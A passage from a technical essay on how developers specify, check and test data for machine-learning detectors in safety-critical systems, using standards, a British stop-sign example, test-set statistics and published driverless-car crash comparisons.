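
During the first three steps, developers also do a safety analysis to look for gaps in the data that could lead to a dangerous error. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) recommends methods that safety engineers already use. In a hazard and operability study, for example, a team applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the data set. For the robot, the team might find that the data set has no images of people at night, or that labellers put boxes in the wrong place when someone carries a ladder.

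Developers must be able to trace every data requirement back to a safety requirement. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves under limited conditions.

Data requirements can also reduce to counting. One example from Abbaspour and colleagues calls for at least 10,000 images, all of them labelled. This usefully rules out a set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 of them labelled. Reviewers are also supposed to confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate, but the example includes no calculation for this. Another requirement is that the data include pedestrians who are no more than 70 per cent hidden, so a data set in which every pedestrian is fully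 visible would pass.

### Relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness

ISO/PAS 8800 lists nine properties of a safe data set, including integrity, traceability and independence. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example published by BSI, uses four broader criteria:

- **Relevance:** the data resembles what the machine will meet in use, including the view from its own camera.
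- **Accuracy:** the labels are correct.
- **Balance:** each class, such as each type of road sign, has enough examples, even if it is rare on the road.
- **Completeness:** the data covers the conditions that affect the model, such as rain or glare, for every class.

According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469, developers should check that every dangerous scenario in the hazard analysis has matching data, and that the test data covers all reasonable variations of it. The dataset for each variation should be large and diverse enough, and the model's outputs should stay stable when the input changes in ways a person would consider unimportant.

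Starting from hazards can help developers identify situations they would otherwise miss. A developer who only balances classes might collect equal numbers of people and pallets but never think of a mechanic kneeling behind a pallet, whom the hazard analysis should include. However, the report's suggestions apply only where the test data already has clear and correct answers, so they assume the accuracy that Hawkins makes a criterion.

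TR 5469's annex of low, middle and high requirements also covers data. At the low grade, developers need some data for each major risk factor. At the middle grade, they also estimate how often each case occurs and compare the data with that estimate. At the high grade, they set stricter rules for covering combinations of conditions. But developers who can't get enough training data for a case may loosen the coverage rule if they record which cases they will check in system tests instead. This exception is realistic, but the cases with too little data are often the ones where a detector most needs it.

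Balancing a data set conflicts with keeping its frequencies realistic. If one encounter in 100,000 involves a kneeling mechanic, a realistic set of 50,000 images will probably contain none, while a balanced set contains thousands. Balanced data helps in training but gives a misleading overall error rate, and Hawkins advises against balancing the final verification data this way.

### A stop sign detector for British roads

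Hawkins applies the criteria to a camera system that detects stop signs for an automated car in Britain. The example is deliberately simplified and covers only one round of development. It starts from three safety requirements:

| Requirement | Content |
|---|---|
| SR1 | Detect stop signs on the planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of frames within 80 metres |
| SR2 | Avoid false detections, with a figure of 99% per frame |
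| SR3 | Place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position |

The figures are supposed to follow from a permitted number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles, but Hawkins doesn't state that number.

The training images come from German roads. There are about 52,000 in 43 classes, which matches the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, a public data set of 51,839 images. Hawkins sets five data requirements and describes how the developers checked each one.

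| Data requirement | Check or remedy |
|---|---|
| DR1: images represent those from the car's camera | The camera was different, but its performance was comparable and its resolution identical |
| DR2: all signs are in use on British roads | Developers removed German signs that don't apply |
| DR3: each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Labellers received training, and reviewers checked random samples |
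| DR4: equal numbers of every sign in the British regulations | Developers merged rare wildlife signs into one class and discarded surplus speed limit signs |
| DR5: images of every viable combination of the listed conditions | Developers added artificial images because there was too little heavy rain |

The first check is incomplete because it mentions only the camera itself, while a footnote to DR1 says that the images should also reflect the camera's position on the car. Germans also drive on the right, so most German signs are on the opposite side of the road from British ones, behind different hedges and parked vans.

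DR2 and DR4 don't fit together. Removing German signs leaves only signs that exist in Britain, but it can't add the British signs that Germany lacks. DR4 calls for equal numbers of all the signs in the British regulations, which define far more than 43. The check compares only the classes already in the data, so it can't detect the missing ones.

The German images may be good enough for the stop sign, because the two countries use almost the same red octagon. In general, though, a model can be less accurate in a country whose signs it wasn't trained on. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, trained 19 models without any German images and then tested them on German signs. The best got 95.0 per cent right, whereas a network trained on German signs can get 99.9 per cent. The comparison is rough because the 19 models had to learn 454 categories instead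 of 43. Britain was not among the ten test regions and data sets, so the results don't show how well a model without British training data would do there.

### More combinations than images

DR5 refers to six conditions. Rain, fog and glare each have four levels, while ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign have three each. The number of combinations is

4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728

Each of the 43 classes of sign has 1,728 combinations of conditions, which makes 74,304 cells to fill. Even if no two images fell into the same cell, 52,000 images would leave 30 per cent of the cells empty. Hawkins's table for the distribution of images over the conditions contains only dashes.

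The word "viable" in DR5 is supposed to keep the task manageable. Heavy fog rules out strong sun glare, for example, so the dataset doesn't need an image of both. But Hawkins doesn't list the viable combinations or say who decides which ones are viable. A developer under pressure could declare a combination unviable because it is hard to photograph.

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026) proposes merging values into groups and testing unlikely combinations more sparsely. It warns that such groups must not hide differences that matter for safety. For example, the group "obscured by 10 per cent" could include both a stop sign with a leaf over its edge and one with a sticker over two of its letters.

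Pairwise coverage, which TR 5469 recommends at its middle grade, is a common way to reduce the task. It requires every value of each condition to appear at least once with every value of each other condition. The six conditions have 183 such pairs of values. Each image covers 15 pairs, so 25 well-chosen images per sign can cover them all, for a total of 1,075 images for 43 signs.

However, pairwise coverage doesn't guarantee that any particular combination of three conditions appears in the data. Hawkins's verification data includes extra images of obscured signs in fog and low light, because experts considered this combination especially difficult. A data set could have complete pairwise coverage without a single such image. Covering all 847 combinations of three values takes more images than pairwise coverage but is still feasible.

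One image per cell also proves very little, because a detector that finds the only obscured sign in fog in the dataset could still miss half of all other such signs.

### Does an average precision of 0.90 secure 95 per cent of frames?

Before setting the data requirements, Hawkins combines the three safety requirements into one target for the model, a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. For one type of sign, average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold changes.

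Suppose a detector finds the stop sign in 90 per cent of frames with no false detections, but misses it in the other 10 per cent at every threshold. Precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.9 and 0 after that, so the area under the precision-recall curve is exactly 0.90. The detector passes, although SR1 requires 95 per cent.

A minimum average precision of 0.95 would help somewhat. Average precision can't be higher than the best recall, so a detector that met this minimum would reach at least 95 per cent recall at some threshold. But the car might use a different threshold, and the average doesn't limit the false detections at any particular threshold.

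The link to SR3 is weaker still. Average precision counts a detection as correct if the predicted box overlaps the true box enough, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. At the common threshold of 0.5, a box with half the sign's area can pass. If software judged distance from the size of that box, it would place a sign 80 metres away at 113 metres, whereas SR3 allows an error of 1.2 metres.

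Hawkins recognises that developers must justify the threshold, and proposes showing that a box that fails the overlap limit also breaks the distance limit. A safety argument needs the reverse, that every box that breaks the distance limit also fails the overlap limit. Measuring SR1, SR2 and SR3 separately would be simpler, and nothing in the example prevents that.

### How many labels are wrong?

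Wrong labels in training data can cause detection errors, and wrong labels in test data can hide them. For example, if labellers overlook kneeling people in the training data, the detector learns to treat them as background. If they overlook kneeling people in the test data, the test does not count the detector's failure to find them as an error.

The simplest way to measure label errors is to draw labels at random and have someone else check them. If a sample of 300 labels contains no errors, developers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all labels are wrong. To show with the same confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 are wrong, they need to check about 3,000 labels and find no errors.

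A random sample of labelled images contains mostly easy ones. If 1 per cent of the images show heavy rain, a sample of 300 includes about three of them, so labellers could mislabel every rainy image and the overall error rate would barely change. Developers should therefore sample each difficult condition separately.

Checking existing boxes also doesn't reveal objects that have no box. To estimate how many were missed, two labellers can mark the same images independently. Suppose one finds 950 people and the other 940, with 900 in common. The estimated total is 950 × 940 / 900, or about 992. Together they found 990, so there are probably about two people that neither labeller found. This assumes that the labellers miss people independently. The estimate will be too low if some people, such as a mechanic in dark overalls, are hard for both labellers to see.

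Developers increasingly let models do much of the labelling. Abbaspour and colleagues cite a 33 to 36 per cent reduction in manual work at almost the same accuracy as human labelling. They also note that people are slow to review a labelling model's errors because these are unpredictable. If the labelling model can't detect kneeling mechanics, they will go unlabelled in the training data and possibly in the test data, where the missing labels hide the detector's own failures to find them. People should label the test data separately, at least for the most dangerous scenes.

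### Near-duplicates

Counting images can greatly overestimate how varied the data is, because a camera on a moving car takes many images of the same sign. If it takes 30 images of each sign, 52,000 images show only about 1,700 different signs, or 40 per class.

Near-duplicates also inflate test results if they end up in both the training and test data. In Hawkins's example, developers set aside 20 per cent of the images in each class for internal testing. If they choose these images one by one, the model will be tested on almost the same views of the same signs it trained on. Zhao and colleagues keep each image and its altered copies in the same set, but two photographs of one sign can still end up in different sets.

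Abbaspour and colleagues describe a method that reduces each image to a short code, so that software can find similar codes in the training and test data. The method can miss a match when two images show the same place from different angles. They also cite a study of two driving data sets, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training and test drives often pass through the same streets. When the researchers separated the drives by location, systems that draw road maps from camera images performed significantly worse. For the robot, the safest way to split the data is by hall and by person.

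### When the background gives away the answer

A model trained on correct and varied labels can still learn the wrong thing, which developers call a shortcut. If most images of people come from the loading bay and most images without people come from the aisles, a detector can score well by recognising the loading bay.

Networks can learn a lot from the backgrounds of images. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), models trained only on backgrounds classified 40 to 50 per cent of normal images correctly, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. *Measuring the Impact of Scene Level Objects on Object Detection* (2024) notes that ordinary test scores don't reveal when a model relies on such cues, because test images from the same source usually contain them too.

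Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, isolated the effect with computer-generated images of 82 German road signs. In some data sets, each sign stood where drivers would expect it, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside. In the others, the backgrounds were random. These are the error rates for one of their networks, with signs seen from the front:

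| Training backgrounds | Tested on expected backgrounds | Tested on random backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Expected | 0.11% | 0.20% |
| Random | 0.12% | 0.17% |

The network trained on expected backgrounds made almost twice as many errors when the backgrounds became random. But the other network also did worse on random backgrounds, so the shortcut probably explains only a small part of the increase. Training on expected backgrounds and testing on random ones gave the worst result in 16 of the 18 comparisons.

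The effect was small because the signs were easy to recognise without the background. A half-hidden person gives a detector much less visual information, so a shortcut may well have a larger effect in that case.

Engineers often use heat maps, which show the parts of an image that influenced a model's answer, to check whether the model has learned a shortcut. In the experiment, training on expected backgrounds usually increased the background's influence, but so did including signs of different shapes, perhaps because the network has to separate a sign from its surroundings to recognise its outline. A heat map that highlights the background is therefore a reason to investigate, but not proof that the model is faulty.

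A more direct test is to change the background and see whether the answer changes. For the robot, testers could photograph the same mechanic in the same posture in several halls, then photograph the halls empty. At its strictest grade, TR 5469's annex also suggests searching the data for unintended correlations, but someone still has to judge which are harmful.

### Rare scenes

If the robot encounters ten people an hour and one in 100,000 of them is a kneeling mechanic, it will meet a kneeling mechanic about once every 10,000 hours. Recording 100 examples would take a million hours of driving, or more than a year with a fleet of 100 robots running day and night.

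Models tend to do worse on classes with few examples. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, a standard network classified 92.6 per cent of all signs correctly, but only 83.8 per cent of those in categories with fewer than 40 test images, which also had few training images. The best model, which was trained on images and text before signs, dropped only from 95.3 to 92.9 per cent. A better model can make up for some missing data, but the remaining errors are far too common for a safety function.

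Developers can stage rare scenes, such as a person kneeling in front of a pallet. Staging is cheap and gives real images, but a few volunteers in new overalls won't represent every mechanic. Some scenes, such as someone falling in front of a moving truck, are too dangerous to stage.

### Can artificial images stand in for real ones?

Simulators can produce any number of dangerous scenes with perfect labels. Whether a simulator is good enough depends on its purpose. In *Synset Signset Germany*, Sielemann, Loercher and colleagues (2025) made artificial images of the 43 classes of traffic signs in the German benchmark. They rendered the signs in three dimensions with realistic light, shadows and camera faults. A network trained on more than 200 photographs of worn signs added dirt and scratches. They then trained sign-recognition networks of the same type on either real or rendered images and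 tested each on both.

| Trained on | Correct on real images | Correct on rendered images |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 99.9% | 89.4% |
| Rendered images | 98.3% | 99.5% |

The rendered images worked well as training data, whereas a network trained on an older simulated data set reached only 76.4 per cent accuracy on the real signs. Still, the network trained on rendered images made 17 times as many errors on real signs as the one trained on real images.

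The rendered images were much less reliable as test data. They overstated the error rate of the network trained on real images about a hundredfold, at 10.6 per cent instead of 0.1, and understated the other network's, at 0.5 per cent instead of 1.7. A developer therefore can't correct a simulated score with a fixed factor. Sielemann and colleagues say that the requirements for test data are considerably higher and need more research.

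Their images also leave out the reflective coating that makes real signs light up in headlights, so they are poor evidence about driving at night.

A high score on real images is weak evidence that artificial data is realistic. *Towards Context-Agnostic Learning Using Synthetic Data* (2020) scored 95.9 per cent on the German road-sign benchmark after training on only one clean drawing per sign. Road signs are designed to be easy to recognise, so the same approach may work less well for detecting mechanics.

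TR 5469 expects developers to support a simulation with evidence, such as measurements of how closely its results match real ones. For the robot, they could recreate several hundred real encounters in the simulator, run the detector on both versions, and count how often it fails in one but not the other. They would have to do this separately for each condition, since a simulator may reproduce daylight accurately but not wet floors.

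Developers can make this comparison only if they have real images, and they need artificial images most for situations where there are none. They can show that a simulator is accurate for people who stand, crouch and kneel on one knee, but they can only extrapolate, perhaps reasonably, that it's also accurate for people who fall.

Hawkins's example relies on much weaker evidence. Its developers used mathematical models to add fog and generative AI to add rain and glare, then inspected random samples. A reviewer can see whether the rain looks real, but not whether the network responds to it as it would to real rain. The verification data also contains artificially altered images. If the same software added rain to both the training and verification images, the network may have learned to handle only that software's rain.

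Abbaspour and colleagues say that adding simulated scenes to the test data provides "objective evidence" that a system meets its safety requirements in extreme conditions. Unless the simulated scenes are compared with real ones, the tests show only how the system performs in the simulator's version of those conditions.

### The conditions nobody listed

All these coverage measures depend on a list of conditions. Hawkins's list omits snow, dirt on the camera lens and distance to the sign, although SR1 applies at up to 80 metres. Distance matters because a faraway sign fills few pixels. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the standard network's score fell from 92.6 to 87.7 per cent on signs smaller than 30 by 30 pixels.

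Adding distance in four steps would raise the number of cells from 74,304 to 297,216. The same 52,000 images could then fill at most 17 per cent of the cells, down from 70 per cent. Coverage would look much poorer because the list had improved, even though the data were the same, so judging developers by the percentage gives them a reason to keep the list short.

Regulators haven't settled how to show that data is adequate. EASA expects test data to cover the whole operational design domain with the necessary completeness and representativeness. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* says that how to demonstrate completeness "remains undetermined". *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) finds no comprehensive process that satisfies both requirements. For driving, *Probabilistic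 Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) describes listing every conceivable situation as impossible.

Developers can partly remedy this by checking their list of categories against recordings. *What Did I Learn?* (2025) describes a measure of how much recorded driving fits the categories. If 2 per cent of the recordings fit none of them, the list is incomplete. But a recording can fit a category and still differ in a way that matters. For example, the construction worker whom SMIRK's filter rejected would have fitted under "pedestrian, upright, walking".

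Statisticians can also estimate the chance of meeting a kind of scene that is not yet in the data. If 20 kinds of scene each appear exactly once in 10,000 recorded encounters, the probability that the next encounter is of a new kind is about 20 in 10,000. A robot that meets ten people an hour would then meet a new kind of scene about every 50 hours. Reducing the estimate to one in 20 million, the limit on missed people derived earlier for this robot, would take at least 20 million recorded encounters. Someone would also have to recognise each new kind of scene as new, which raises the problem of the list again.

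Developers can show that their data covers the conditions they listed, but they have no accepted method for putting an upper bound on how often the machine will meet an unlisted condition that makes the detector fail.

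## What can a test set prove?

Developers don't need a complete list of conditions if they can test the detector on a large random sample of real encounters, because scenes that nobody thought of then turn up in the test about as often as in use. The sample size required makes this difficult.

### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a detector misses each person with probability *p*, and its misses are independent. The chance that it finds all of *n* people is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the miss probability is below *p*, testers need so many people that a detector exactly at the limit would find them all at most 5 per cent of the time:

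(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so

n ≥ 3/p

The rule also applies to hours of operation. At a failure rate of λ per hour, the chance of no failure in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5 per cent when T is about 3/λ.

| Limit to be shown | Needed without a failure |
|---|---|
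| 1 missed person in 100 | 300 encounters |
| 1 missed person in 10,000 | 30,000 encounters |
| 1 missed person in 20 million | 60 million encounters |
| 1 dangerous failure in 1 million hours | 3 million hours, or 340 years |
| 1 dangerous failure in 10 million hours | 30 million hours, or 3,400 years |

The third row is the limit derived earlier for the factory robot's detector, and the fourth is PL d for the complete protective stop. A hundred robots running day and night would need 3.4 years to complete the test in the fourth row and 34 years for the one in the last row.

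A 95 per cent confidence level means that a detector exactly at the limit would fail the test 95 times in 100. It doesn't mean that a detector that passes has a 95 per cent probability of being good enough. Even a detector that misses half as many people as the limit allows has only a 22 per cent chance of passing without a miss, and one that misses a tenth as many has a 74 per cent chance. A sensible test plan therefore permits some failures and makes the test longer. With one permitted failure the required test length becomes 4.7/p, and with three it becomes 7.8/p. Testers have to choose the number of permitted failures in advance, because a team that extends the test each time a failure occurs gives itself extra chances to pass.

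### Where the 26,393 images come from

The zero-failure rule doesn't suit a component that may fail fairly often, such as the aircraft sign detector, which may miss the sign in a tenth of its images. Testers have to measure its miss rate and know how far off the measurement could be. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality for this:

P(|R − r| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Here R is the true miss rate, r the rate measured on *n* independent images, and ε the tolerance. If testers accept a probability δ of exceeding the tolerance, they need

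n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai allows a miss rate of 0.1 in the test and 0.124 in use. Half of that gap serves as a safety margin, which leaves a tolerance of 0.012. With δ set to 0.001, ln(2/δ) is 7.6009, and 2 × 0.012² is 0.000288. Dividing the first by the second gives just over 26,392, so the test needs 26,393 images.

Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about how the errors are distributed, and Pai calls the result a pessimistic worst case. Pai's alternative, the normal approximation to the binomial distribution, would need only about 6,800 images for the same figures. For rare failures, the inequality requires far too many images. Measuring a miss rate to within 1 in 10,000 at 95 per cent confidence would take 184 million images, while the zero-failure rule needs 30,000 to show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

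Pai also suggests using the formula to size the training set. But the formula holds only for a model that was fixed before the images were sampled, and training changes the model to fit its images. A bound for training data has to allow for every model that training could have produced, which makes it much looser.

The 26,393 images establish only the miss rate per image. Showing that the whole component meets its limit of 2 missed signs in 10,000 requires a separate test of 15,000 independent approaches to a sign, with no missed warnings.

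### A million images from one drive

A robot that records ten images a second collects a million in about 28 hours. If its detector makes no mistakes on them, its error rate seems to be below 1 in 330,000 by the zero-failure rule.

The robot meets ten people an hour, though, so the recording contains only about 280 encounters. If each lasts five seconds, 14,000 of the million images show a person, in groups of 50 that look much alike. Statisticians convert such groups into an effective sample size:

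effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of images, *m* is the number in each group, and ρ measures how strongly the results within a group agree. ρ is 0 if the detector's errors are independent and 1 if its results within a group are always all right or all wrong. Developers can estimate ρ from a test that contains some misses by checking how often the detector also misses the other images in an encounter with a missed image. If it misses 1 per cent of all images but about half of the others in such encounters, ρ is about 0.5.

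With ρ = 0.5, the 14,000 images are equivalent to about 550 independent ones. With ρ = 1, the cautious choice when the test has no misses from which to estimate ρ, they are equivalent to 280. Zero misses would then show only that the detector misses fewer than about one person in 93. The number of independent trials could be closer to fifteen if the same fifteen employees, in the same work clothes, account for all 280 encounters.

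Testers should count encounters, people, days and halls, and report the number of images only as a detail. Making a recording of the same shift longer adds little evidence compared with making a shorter recording in each of fifty halls.

### Testing where the machine will work

The calculation also assumes that the test encounters are representative of the conditions in which the detector will be used. The detector from the first section fails only on people who kneel in dark overalls against a dark pallet. In a warehouse where that scene makes up 1 encounter in 100,000, a test of 30,000 encounters has a 74 per cent chance of finding no failure. The testers would then report fewer than 1 miss in 10,000 encounters, which would be correct for that warehouse. But in the repair bay the scene makes up 1 encounter in 100, so the miss rate there is a hundred times the reported limit.

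Running a larger test in the warehouse would not fix this. Testers would have to sample the repair bay, or know how often each scene occurs in both places and reweight the results. Conditions can also change after the test, so a summer result may not hold in December.

### Labels have to be better than the detector

A test compares the detector's answers with labels, and some labels are wrong. Suppose the detector may miss at most 1 person in 10,000. The testers collect 30,000 encounters, each with one person. The labellers overlook 1 person in 1,000, so they wrongly label 30 encounters as empty.

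If the detector finds those 30 people, the test counts 30 false detections. Someone reviews them and corrects the labels, so little harm is done. But if the detector misses them, which is quite likely when they are hard to see, the test counts 30 correct answers. The detector then gets a perfect score even though its true miss rate is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times the limit.

Labellers can also mark a person where there is only a coat on a hook. At the same error rate, that adds 30 apparent misses to a test in which a detector at the limit would actually miss about three people. Reviewers can correct these errors by checking every image where the label and the detector disagree. They have no reason to check the images where the two agree, so label errors that count in the detector's favour remain.

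Keeping label errors to a tenth of the limit requires an error rate below 1 in 100,000. Showing this under the zero-failure rule takes 300,000 checked labels without a mistake, and the checkers must be able to see the people whom the labellers missed. For low limits, labels that don't come from the camera image work better. If testers send a volunteer into the aisle at a planned time, they know that someone is there even if dark overalls make the person hard to see in the image. Radio tags on staff could provide such labels in ordinary operation.

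### Using the same test set again

A detector that fails its test goes back to the developers, who revise it and want to test it again. Suppose they try 20 versions, none of them better than the limit. Each has a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. If the results were independent, the chance that at least one version passes would be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

In practice, the developers usually learn more than that the detector failed. They see the three people it missed, add similar images to the training data, and run the test again. The new version finds all three. Because the developers have now used the test set for tuning, they can't tell from this result whether the detector has become better at finding such people in general or only at finding these three.

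A fresh test set for every revision solves the problem and costs another 30,000 encounters each time. A cheaper way is to let an independent team hold the test set and report only whether a version passed. If the developers also stop at the first pass, they can still use the same set up to *k* times, as long as it contains

n ≥ ln(k / 0.05) / p

encounters. For 20 attempts at a limit of 1 in 10,000, that is about 60,000 encounters, only twice as many as for a single attempt. The saving depends on discipline. Once anyone describes the missed people to the developers, even over lunch, the formula no longer holds. And developers badly need to know what went wrong, so most teams will want one set of failures to study and another that they never see.

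### Getting by with fewer encounters

Several methods reduce the number of real encounters needed, each by relying on an assumption. The examples below use the limit of 1 missed person in 10,000, which takes 30,000 encounters to show directly.

Testing by hazardous scenario helps with rare scenes. Suppose 1 encounter in 1,000 involves someone kneeling. Testers stage 300 of these, and the detector finds everyone, which shows that it misses fewer than 1 kneeling person in 100. It therefore misses a kneeling person in fewer than 1 in 100,000 encounters overall, a tenth of the limit. Waiting for 300 such encounters in normal operation would take about 300,000 encounters. The testers have to assume that they know how often people kneel and that their volunteers resemble real mechanics. People walking upright make up nearly all encounters and still need about 33,000 trials, because a network that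 finds kneeling people may miss some who are upright.

Importance sampling applies the same idea to simulation. The simulator produces dangerous scenes far more often than they occur, and each failure then counts for correspondingly less:

estimated failure probability = (1/N) Σ 1(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)

The sum runs over N simulated encounters. The term 1(xᵢ) is 1 if the detector fails and 0 otherwise, P is how often the scene occurs in use, and Q is how often the simulator produces it. Suppose someone is kneeling in 1 in 1,000 encounters in use but in half of 10,000 simulated ones, and the detector misses 50 of the kneeling people in the simulation and nobody else. Each miss has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated failure rate in use is 50 × 0.002 / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000 encounters.

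That estimate is well below the limit, but it ignores the uncertainty about the ordinary scenes. The 5,000 ordinary encounters without a miss show only that the detector misses fewer than 6 people in 10,000 in such scenes. A single miss among them would have added 2 in 10,000 to the estimate, twice the limit. Developers can reduce this uncertainty by simulating more ordinary encounters, which takes little effort. A harder problem is the assumption that the detector fails on the same people in simulation as in reality. The rendered road signs in the previous section, which overstated one network's error rate about a hundredfold, suggest that developers shouldn't take this for granted. The estimate also treats any scene that the simulator never produces as if it never happens in reality.

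Conservative Bayesian inference uses evidence from before the test. Suppose engineers are confident to a degree θ that the miss probability is no higher than some goal p₀, and they won't commit themselves to anything more. The method then assumes the least favourable belief that fits this statement. After *n* encounters without a miss, their confidence that the miss probability is at most *p* is at least

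θ(1 − p₀)ⁿ / [θ(1 − p₀)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

If they begin 90 per cent sure that the detector misses no more than 1 person in 100,000, they need about 8,300 encounters without a miss to be 95 per cent sure that it misses no more than 1 in 10,000. If they begin only 50 per cent sure, they need about 33,000, so the method doesn't reduce the testing needed. They therefore need good evidence for their starting confidence. For conventional software, engineers can cite decades of experience with careful development. Nobody has a comparable record linking how learned detectors were trained to how often they later failed, so this is the weakest of the methods for the factory robot.

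Splitting the task between redundant channels gives the largest reduction in the number of test encounters needed. If the robot stops when either of two detectors finds a person, and their misses are independent, each needs to miss fewer than 1 person in 100. Showing this takes 300 encounters per detector. But if 1 person in 1,000 is invisible to both, the pair misses ten times as many people as the limit allows, and a test of 300 encounters has a 74 per cent chance of including none of them. Checking that two channels don't fail together takes as many encounters as testing the pair directly. Nagao and Machida's measurements showed that the misses of two neural networks given the same images aren't independent.

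### Driverless miles

Driverless cars provide the largest body of field evidence about machines that depend on learned perception. In 2016, the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, examined whether test driving was a practical way to demonstrate their safety and estimated how far they would have to drive (Schneier quotes the abstract in *AI vs. Human Drivers*). American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so under the zero-failure rule the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would have needed twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

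That was a discouraging figure for the test fleets of the time. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It publishes its crash rates next to those of human drivers in the same areas. Its percentages work out at roughly these numbers:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
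| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | −95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | −82% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | −82% |
| Injured pedestrian | 7 | 93 | −93% |

Waymo takes its own crash figures from the reports it must file with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, and counts crashes regardless of fault. The human figures come from police reports and official mileage for the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for the about 32 per cent that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction for injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent, instead of 82.

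The difference is too large to be due to chance, although there were only three serious crashes. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that count runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes, and even 8.8 would be 85 per cent below the human figure.

IIHS's independent study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), supports the overall picture. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers read several companies' reports of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22 per cent of them. Waymo's driverless cars accounted for 64 of those. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. IIHS found an 81 per cent reduction in injury crashes, almost exactly Waymo's own figure.

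The results by city vary much more. IIHS puts Waymo's crash rate in San Francisco 35 per cent below that of human drivers, while Waymo reports 90 per cent fewer injury crashes there. The figures cover different years, and IIHS also counts crashes that only damaged property. In Austin, IIHS found a crash rate 4 per cent above that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

### What the critics say

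The notes to the podcast episode *Limitations of Robotaxi Safety Claims with Phil Koopman* (Center for Auto Safety, 2026) list several objections to such comparisons. One of the weaker ones is that robotaxis often drive empty, so fewer people are on board to get hurt. But airbags also deploy in empty Waymos, and crashes with airbag deployments fell by as much as crashes with injuries. Injuries to pedestrians, which don't depend on how many people are in the car, fell even more.

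Another objection is that robotaxis put others at risk by stopping or braking for no reason. If they did this often, other drivers should run into them more. According to *Rise of the machines*, the journal article on the IIHS study, other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40 per cent less often than they hit human drivers' cars, and Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 per cent less often. Some needless braking could explain why the first reduction is smaller, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

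The human average is a low standard because it includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Waymo cites a comparison of insurance claims over 25 million miles, made with the reinsurer Swiss Re, that partly addresses this by using human drivers in recent car models as a baseline. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer claims for bodily injury than those drivers. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more informative, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

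The objection about changing software is harder to answer. Waymo pools the 271 million miles from many versions of the software and several generations of vehicle because smaller groups would be too small to analyse. Strictly, the zero-failure rule requires a new count for each version. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have a serious crash about every 4.7 million miles, so a new version would need to drive 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it is better than they are. Waymo drives millions of miles a week and could reach that total within weeks or a few months if the version stayed in service that long. Even then, as the Center for Auto Safety points out, a good record wouldn't prove that the cars are safe in new cities with different conditions.

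A smaller company can't do this. Amazon's robotaxi firm Zoox had driven three million miles when it published its safety method in August 2026. Three million miles without a serious crash would show only that such crashes happen less than once in a million miles, and human drivers have them far less often than that. Zoox therefore predicts its rate by adding up the estimated risks from the driving software, the vehicle and fleet operations, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). The prediction depends on every assumption in those estimates being right, and Zoox had recalled its entire fleet three weeks before it published the method. Other companies are even harder to assess. IIHS notes that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, which is needed to calculate a crash rate, and Axios' *Autonomous vehicles’ blind spot* (2026) concludes that there is no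 common measure for comparing safety claims.

Waymo itself says that it has not yet driven enough miles to draw conclusions about deaths. With so few events, one crash can decide the result. In January 2025, a Tesla travelling at 98 miles per hour hit a line of cars at a red light in San Francisco and killed someone. One of the struck cars bumped an empty Waymo waiting in the line. According to *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026), this crash makes up a third of a statistical case that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than New York's professional ride-hail drivers. It would be reasonable to exclude the crash because the Waymo did nothing wrong, but crashes in which the human driver did nothing wrong would then have to be excluded too. Police databases often lack the detail needed to identify them.

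### From crash rates to safety integrity

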